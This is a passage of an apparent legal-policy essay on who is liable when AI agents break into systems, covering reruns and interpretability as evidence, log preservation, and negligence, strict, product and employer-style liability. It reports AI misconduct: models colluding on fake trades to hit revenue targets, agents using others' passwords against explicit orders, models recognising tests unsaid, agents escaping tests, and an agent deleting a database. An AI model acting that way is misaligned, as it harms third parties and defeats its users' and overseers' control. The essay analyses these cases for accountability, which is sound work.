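An agent's behavior can also depend on the other agents it deals with. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), language models run coffee businesses, and some receive a revenue target. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra sold each other 30 kg of coffee at about 60 times the market price so that each could record $30,000 of revenue. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second business, Astra proposed a similar scheme, but Claude refused. A rerun with Claude as the trading partner would therefore have made Astra look harmless if judged only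 by completed trades. *CoffeeBench* also ran each pairing only three times, and even three out of three is consistent with a true rate as low as 29%.

The measured rate also depends on where the runs start. If the agent reaches the rival's login page in half its runs and uses the password in 80% of those, the rate is 40% from the beginning of the job but 80% from the login page. The 40% figure is better evidence of what someone could foresee when assigning the job, while the 80% figure is better evidence of how the agent behaves once a login page blocks its way. The agent may also recognise a dummy server as a test and behave better than it did in the original incident.

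The test is much less useful if the developer has replaced the model since the break-in. Suppose the new version logs in 5 times out of 100. That suggests a true rate of 2% to 11% for the new version, but gives no reliable estimate for the old one. The developer might present the result as proof that the original login was a fluke, while the rival might argue that the developer had fixed a defect. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 407, the rival could not use a later improvement to prove negligence or a defect, although a judge may admit it if the developer disputes that the improvement was feasible.

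Sometimes nobody can run the old version. METR had no access to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either, according to Henry.

### Readings from inside a model

A language model represents information as long lists of numbers, called *activations*, as it runs. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. In the price-list case, they might look for signs that the agent had represented the password as belonging to somebody else, even if this never appeared in its trace.

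*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one model to turn activations into a written description and a second to reconstruct the activations from it. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. Other methods supported the finding.

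This could matter in cases like Anthropic's 2026 break-ins, where the models' instructions described real computers as a simulation. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Even a correct description of information the model had may not show that the information influenced its choice. Researchers can test for that influence by suppressing the information inside the model and running the job again, but this has the same difficulties as other reruns.

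Another method, the Jacobian lens, picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that discards noisy data and filters out spurious results. They ask readers to treat it like preliminary work that a colleague presents at a lab meeting, and an opposing lawyer would cite that request to challenge evidence based on the method.

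Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months, partly because of the growing need to investigate misbehaviour after the event. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text already support Anthropic's production monitors, but that they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If such readings are too unreliable for that role, they should not be the main evidence against a defendant.

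Even a perfect reading would be no evidence of what the employee in Version 3 knew or wanted.

### Getting the evidence into court

An American prosecutor can generally use the employee's own messages against the employee without an expert, but traces raise more questions. The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, applies only to statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a marker Google Earth had placed automatically on a satellite image was not hearsay. A court could treat a trace the same way, but whoever offers it would still have to show that it is genuine. Judges can also exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. A trace carries that risk because it reads like a confession, and jurors may mistake it for one.

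A party that offers reruns of an agent or readings of its internal states as evidence needs an expert witness. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. Judges can consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards govern its use, and how widely specialists accept it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions.

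Reruns should do fairly well on this test. The other side's expert can repeat them, and the sampling error is easy to calculate. The parties would mainly dispute how closely the copy matched the original job. Readings of the model's internals would have more trouble, because nobody has established how often a reading of a single decision is wrong, and an outsider cannot check one without access to the model's weights.

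Proposed Rule 707 covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The evidence would have to meet the reliability conditions of Rule 702 if that rule would apply to the same evidence given as testimony by a person. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the draft for comment in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. The rule is not in force and, under the rule-making timetable, cannot take effect before December 2027.

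The draft would matter if a lawyer had a language model label 1,300 transcripts "deliberate" or "accidental" and gave the labels to the jury. It would have little effect on reruns, because an expert would normally present them and Rule 702 already applies to expert testimony. It probably would not cover the agent's trace if a party offers it only as a record of what the agent wrote.

### Who holds the logs

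The evidence is usually scattered. The employee has the original message, the deployer may have the agent's commands, and the rival has its server records. Often only the developer has the model itself and the full trace, since some developers show customers only a summary of the trace. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that responsibility will fall on the people who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. Control of the evidence can also work against the user. In Version 4, the employee's best defence is the order to stay out, and the surviving copy may be on the deployer's servers.

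Records of the same event may also conflict. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* mentions a recent Delaware case in which the court had both a board's official minutes and AI-generated transcripts. An agent's final report to its user could likewise conflict with its command log.

In federal civil cases, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it fails to do so and nobody can replace the lost records, a judge can order measures to repair the damage under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. A developer that routinely deletes traces after 30 days will therefore often face no penalty if the rival discovers the break-in on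 day 40.

Once a dispute has begun, a court can require a company to keep more records. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing copyright claims by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices, and the obligation to keep saving new logs ended that autumn. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to be kept for at least six months. An agent that looks up prices would probably fall outside that category.

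A rerun needs the old model, its default instructions and its settings as well as the logs. A judge could probably treat these as electronic records that the developer must preserve, but only if the developer knows early enough that a dispute is coming. So the rival's lawyers should ask for the exact model version in their first letter, before the developer retires it.

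## Rules that can apply where the tool framing fails

Even with the right model version and complete logs, a court may find that no person intended a break-in. The rival whose price list leaked then needs a claim that does not depend on intent. Some rules still treat the agent as a tool but hold its user or developer liable anyway. Others treat the agent a little like an employee, a defective product or a company.

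### Barring the excuse by statute

California has kept the tool framing by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added *section 1714.46* to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban, in force since 1 January 2026, as "narrow but targeted". It would have stopped Air Canada from blaming its chatbot as a separate entity, if that was really the airline's argument.

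Defendants keep every other defence and can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also blame other people or companies, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*. In Version 4 of the price-list example, where the employee ordered the agent to stay out of the rival's systems, the firm could not tell a Californian jury that the agent acted on its own. It could say that it gave a clear order, that it had no reason to expect disobedience, and that the developer had built an unreliable agent. This is close to the forbidden argument, and judges will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

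The statute also gives the rival no new claim, so if the rival sues for negligence, it still has to prove that somebody was careless. The section concerns civil actions, so it doesn't help a prosecutor who has to prove intentional access under the hacking law.

Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson also prefers to apply existing rules to the companies behind AI. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in April that Ferguson told lawmakers the agency would use its current powers against deceptive claims about AI and fraud that AI makes easier. Those powers cover unfair or deceptive practices by "persons, partnerships, or corporations", so an agent cannot be the offender. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so its law is one of the easier ones to apply when an agent gives customers false information.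 But the law protects consumers, and it would probably not help a firm whose price list was taken by a competitor's agent.

### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, counts it among the traditional doctrines that AI has yet to displace. Applying the rule to AI agents is attractive because the firm that benefits from the work also pays for the damage, and the victim does not have to find out what anyone at the firm was thinking.

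The rule also covers acts the employer has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival's bus and caused a crash. The company had given its drivers a printed card telling them not to race or obstruct other buses. The court held that the company could still be liable, because the driver was trying to win passengers for it. If the same rule applied to software, the order in Version 4 to stay out would not protect the firm from liability, since the agent broke in to do the firm's job.

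An employer is not liable for harm an employee causes while on what a judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own", such as a long detour to visit a friend. *Acting with AI* applies this rule to what it calls autonomous drift, where an agent takes a path that the user didn't choose and the developer didn't specifically foresee. It pairs the rule with strict product liability, which makes sense because a finding that the agent had gone on a frolic might otherwise leave the victim with nobody to sue.

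It is hard to say what would count as a frolic for an AI agent, though, because the usual American test is whether the employee meant to serve the employer at all, and an agent doesn't run personal errands. An agent that starts mining cryptocurrency halfway through a search for prices has clearly left the job, but one that breaks into a server to get the prices is still doing it. Another approach comes from *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of a dry dock and flooded it. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the Second Circuit held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a foreseeable risk of docking a ship there. A court could apply this test to an agent without looking for a motive.

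#### Mobley v. Workday

Commentators often cite *Mobley v. Workday* as a step towards employer-style liability for AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 am, less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Derek Mobley sue Workday as an agent of the employers that had rejected him, because they had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She thought it didn't matter that software did the rejecting, since distinguishing between human and software decision-makers could gut discrimination law. In May 2025, she allowed his age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

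The agent in this case is Workday, the company, and Lin did not hold that a program can be anyone's agent. The surviving claims allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice excludes a protected group more often than others, which does not require intent to discriminate. So the case is good authority that a vendor can share responsibility for decisions its customers delegate to it, but it does not help a court decide whether a break-in by an AI agent counts as its user's wrongdoing.

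#### Objections

*AI Agents are not ready* argues that agency law does not suit AI agents, for three reasons. First, the law assumes one principal and one agent, but trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Second, an AI agent cannot fulfil an agent's legal duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Third, the threat of liability cannot deter an AI agent, and causation is hard to trace through so many companies.

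The point about deterrence is the weakest. Victims usually sue the employer because the employee has no money, and the rule is meant to make employers choose, train and supervise their workers better. A firm can also choose, train and supervise AI agents better, or stop using them. Duties owed to the employer also matter less than they seem to, because an employee who steals from the employer may still make the employer liable to a customer.

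The difficulty of identifying a single principal is much more serious. Courts have faced a similar problem when one business lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores. The stevedores told the driver what to lift, but not how to work the crane. The driver carelessly injured someone, and the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable, even though the hire contract called him the stevedores' employee.

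By the same reasoning, a user who tells an agent what to fetch resembles the stevedores, and the developer who shaped how it fetches resembles the harbour authority. Employer-style liability might therefore fall on the developer more often than supporters of that liability expect. A deployer that added its own tools and default instructions would be somewhere between the user and the developer.

An agent's discretion also complicates employer-style liability. A business is generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, and courts often identify contractors by how little the business controls their work. A user who never checks on an agent would look more like someone who had hired a contractor, and so would escape liability by supervising less. Legislators who want employer-style liability would have to specify that an agent counts as an employee no matter how much freedom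 it has.

The rules would also have to provide that an agent can commit a wrong, since the Ninth Circuit regards such software as a tool. In a negligence claim, a judge could avoid this problem by comparing the agent with a careful human researcher. For a wrong that requires intent, the judge would also need a theory of attributed intent.

### Negligence

Negligence law needs no special theory of agents, because liability depends on whether a person or company took reasonable care. A defendant who failed to take such care pays for the resulting harm. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) criticizes "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that opaque and unpredictable AI is uniquely disruptive and defeats existing law. Human decisions are imperfect too, and Herbosch proposes modestly changing tort law rather than replacing it.

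This is persuasive about the standard of care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or B < PL. The firm whose agents do 50,000 tasks a year and break into something five times could require approval before any new login. Suppose this would cost $150,000 a year in staff time and prevent four of the five break-ins. If each break-in costs the victim $100,000, the approval step would avoid $400,000 of harm a year, so leaving it out is careless.

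The firm's customers and suppliers can make this calculation without understanding the model, but they need the break-in rate and the cost of the precaution, which may be known only to the firm or the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the laboratories hold the evidence. Court-ordered disclosure can help, but only after the victim has found somebody to sue.

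The rival may be unable to identify the defendant if its only evidence is a login from an address that thousands of agents share. Lior points to *market-share liability*, which California's highest court introduced in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff's mother had taken a drug during pregnancy that later harmed her daughter, and nobody could tell which company had made the pills. The court allowed each manufacturer to be held liable in proportion to its share of sales. Sales were a fair guide to risk because the pills were chemically the same. Agents can differ in risk, so a developer with 40% of the market and a very obedient agent would have good reason to object to paying for 40% of the break-ins.

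Another obstacle, which isn't specific to AI, is that courts often refuse to compensate negligence victims for purely financial loss, where nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged. The loss from a copied price list may well be of that kind. A hospital patient who gets the wrong dose from an agent has a much better claim than the rival.

### Strict liability

If the firm adds the approval step, one break-in a year still happens. Under negligence law the victim bears the $100,000 loss because the firm was careful, while under strict liability the firm pays it.

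The choice between negligence and strict liability can affect whether a firm carries on an activity, as well as who pays for the damage, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. Suppose the agents earn the firm $60,000 a year after it has paid for the approvals, but do $100,000 of damage. The firm will keep using them under negligence law but stop under strict liability, because only then must it pay for the damage.

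Strict liability can also shut down agents that do more good than harm. It would do so here if the firm's customers gained a further $70,000 from the agents' quicker service and the firm couldn't charge for it. Whether a legislature should adopt strict liability depends largely on whether agents create more hidden costs than hidden benefits, and nobody has good figures for either.

American judges already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must be uncommon and must carry a highly significant risk of *physical* harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A laboratory that tests a model's ability to attack power stations might meet both conditions, but an agent that looks up prices meets neither. The Restatement's rules for keepers of dangerous animals would not cover agents either,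 so for most agents strict liability would have to come from legislation.

The Future of Life Institute published a model state bill in July 2026 that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect, or a loss of human control over the model, and they would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to someone else. But the bill covers only catastrophes, so the rival could not use it to recover for its price list.

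A duty to pay is also least useful in a catastrophe, because a company that has caused $1 trillion of damage will go bankrupt long before it has compensated everyone. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) wants AI companies to be liable both for catastrophic risks and for the conduct of their systems. In a 2024 paper, Weil suggested making companies pay for the risk before a disaster happens. When a model caused a small harm in a way that could have caused a far larger one, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

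Suppose a certain kind of break-in has a one in 10,000 chance of shutting down a power grid, which would cost $50 billion. The extra award for each such break-in would be $5 million. The method is sound in principle, but someone has to estimate the probability, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The award could then be anywhere from $500,000 to $50 million.

### Product liability

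Under product liability, whoever made a defective product pays for the harm it causes. The victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone intended it. For a defective design, most American courts also require evidence of a reasonable alternative design, which brings the claim close to negligence. In Version 4, the rival might argue that the developer could have blocked any password the user had not supplied.

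Courts have often hesitated to call software a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself, and a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the chatbot proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the case as part of a trend and notes that AI can change after it goes on sale, which makes it harder to say what the design was.

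The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would settle the question by making AI systems products under federal law. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists four claims against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a deployer would be liable for substantially modifying a system or deliberately misusing it, but could ask to be dropped from a case if the developer was available and solvent. The employee's firm in Version 4 neither substantially modified the system nor deliberately misused it, so the rival would have to sue the developer.

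The Future of Life Institute's broader model bill on products would let a victim recover full damages from any developer, distributor or deployer that shared responsibility. The companies would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Judges would consider whether the model had adequate human controls, security and testing before release.

#### The European directive

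The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, except free open-source software that is not supplied commercially. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for that behaviour. This has much the same purpose as California's statute, but the directive also provides a legal claim.

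The directive also lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has if the victim presents a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can make a similar, rebuttable presumption where a defect is at least likely but the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. These rules would matter a great deal in a case that depended on a reasoning trace or an old model version.

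But the rival could not use these rules, because only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, or the loss of data that they did not use for professional purposes. The directive would apply if an agent deleted someone's family photographs, but a company whose prices were copied by an agent has to rely on national law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

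A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it controlled the product. After the break-ins of 2026, developers will have trouble using this defence for unauthorised access.

### Duties for the agent itself

All of these rules concern a person or company. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law also impose duties on the agent. Developers would design agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when a user orders otherwise. O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to their users and willing to commit crimes for them.

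O'Keefe and colleagues would make an AI agent a *legal actor*, which has legal duties but no rights of its own. It would not be a *legal person*, such as a company, which can own property and sue. They see no contradiction in separating duties from rights, since a legislature can decide which legal capacities to give an entity.

A law-following agent would refuse to use the stolen password in Versions 1 and 2 (if an agent replaced the script) and the leaked one in Version 3. This improves on rules that take effect only after the break-in. The proposal would also make some evidence more useful, because a trace in which the agent recognises that a password belongs to a stranger would be good evidence that it had broken its duty.

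A court cannot fine an agent that breaks the law, so the statute would still need a penalty for the developer or the deployer. Lawmakers would again have to choose between strict liability and negligence. The break-ins of 2026 showed that developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will obey a simple order, so requiring perfect compliance would in effect impose strict liability.

Agents would also need to make legal judgments that lawyers find hard. Whether a program may copy prices from a public web page can depend on the country, the site's terms and how the program gets past a technical barrier. An agent that refused whenever it was in doubt would be useless for research, and one that followed its best guess would sometimes commit crimes. A list of flat prohibitions, such as a ban on using credentials the agent was not given, would be easier to test and would have prevented the break-in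 in Version 3.

### Giving the agent a legal identity

*How to Count AIs* (2026) begins with how hard it is to identify which AI caused a harm. AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split up, merge or disappear. An agent may also consist of several models working together. The paper separates two tasks: connecting each action to a human who can answer for it, and sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give the units themselves a reason to behave.

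Its solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of company that AI systems would run and humans would own. An A-corp could hold money, make contracts and be sued. The AIs running it would have a reason to keep unreliable agents away from its accounts, because they would lose the money if those agents caused harm. This replies to the objection that liability cannot deter an AI. A system that needs money to pursue its goal can be deterred by a threat to that money, whether or not it minds being punished.

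Whether a fine deters an agent depends on the agent's goals. A well-designed agent might accept a fine to finish a job by Friday, as some companies do. It might also have no stake in next year's budget if its only goal is to complete the price list.

The older objection to personhood is that humans could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017. If the firm in Version 4 ran its agent through an A-corp with $1,000 in the bank, the rival could win its case but collect only $1,000. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance. Judges might also hold the firm liable if the A-corp was a sham, as they sometimes do when a parent company uses a subsidiary as its alter ego.

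Politicians have been unreceptive to legal personhood for AI. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the Commission consider "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. People who reject personhood can still accept the first half of *How to Count AIs*. A register that connects every agent to an owner would serve much the same purpose as Weinstock's digital dog collar, without requiring the agent to own anything.

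### What legislators are considering

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

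This policy works only if the lawsuits can succeed. Stanciuc reports that Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet nobody would be liable under current law. That is too sweeping when somebody was careless and negligence law covers the loss, but it fairly describes Version 4 if the firm and the developer both took reasonable care. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

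Several members of Congress want to fill them:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers | Their models take unintended actions against third parties |
| Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Their AI causes harm, even if they took reasonable care |
| Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill | Developers | They fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills |

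The SAFE AI Act is the most recent proposal. Three members of the House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text followed on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) call the bill's liability rules ambitious but note that most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

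The SAFE rule fits Versions 3 and 4 well, since nobody asked for the break-in and the rival is a third party. It might not help PocketOS, the company whose coding agent deleted its database, because PocketOS was a customer. The rental firms that lost their bookings would have a better claim. The draft will also need to specify whose intention determines whether an action is "unintended". If a user orders a break-in, the developer did not intend it, but it would be odd to make the developer pay for a user's crime on the same terms as for its own model acting against instructions.

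Hawley and Murphy's approach would help the rival less. Logging in with a password from a public website takes almost no hacking skill, so a developer could put reasonable limits on its model's skills and still have an agent that does this. Some senators would go further and impose criminal as well as civil liability on makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Such a criminal statute would have to specify a mental element, and the most obvious candidate is recklessness in deploying a system.

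According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently, but it doesn't have to show that anyone intended the hacking. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue a research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. Any fine would go to public funds, and the companies whose systems the agents entered would still have to bring their own claims.

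### One disobedient agent under each rule

Suppose the rival in Version 4 spends $100,000 on investigators after the break-in. The employee gave a clear order and had no reason to doubt that the agent would follow it. The developer's tests had shown the agent ignoring such orders in 2 jobs out of 100, but the developer had not told its customers.

| Rule | Who pays the rival | Is intent needed? | What goes wrong |
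|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Whoever is liable on other grounds | Depends on the claim | It creates no claim of its own |
| Employer-style liability | The firm, or perhaps the developer | Not by the employer | The agent's act must first count as a wrong |
| Negligence | Perhaps the developer, for not warning anyone | No | The loss may be purely financial |
| Strict liability, as in the SAFE draft | The developer | No | It is not yet law |
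| EU product liability | Nobody | No | The rival is a company |
| Law-following duty | The developer, if the statute makes it pay | Depends on the law the agent broke | Developers cannot guarantee obedience |
| Legal identity for the agent | The agent's own company | Depends on the claim | It may have no money |

If the developer had published the 2% figure and the firm had used the agent anyway, the negligence claim against the developer would be weaker and the one against the firm stronger, because the firm would have known that about one order in fifty would fail. Strict liability would still make the developer pay in full, unless the statute let it recover part of the money from a careless customer. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for more research into combining approaches to liability. A right of recovery would be a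 useful place to start, because if the developer always pays the full amount, it has little reason to publish its failure rates and its customers have little reason to read them.
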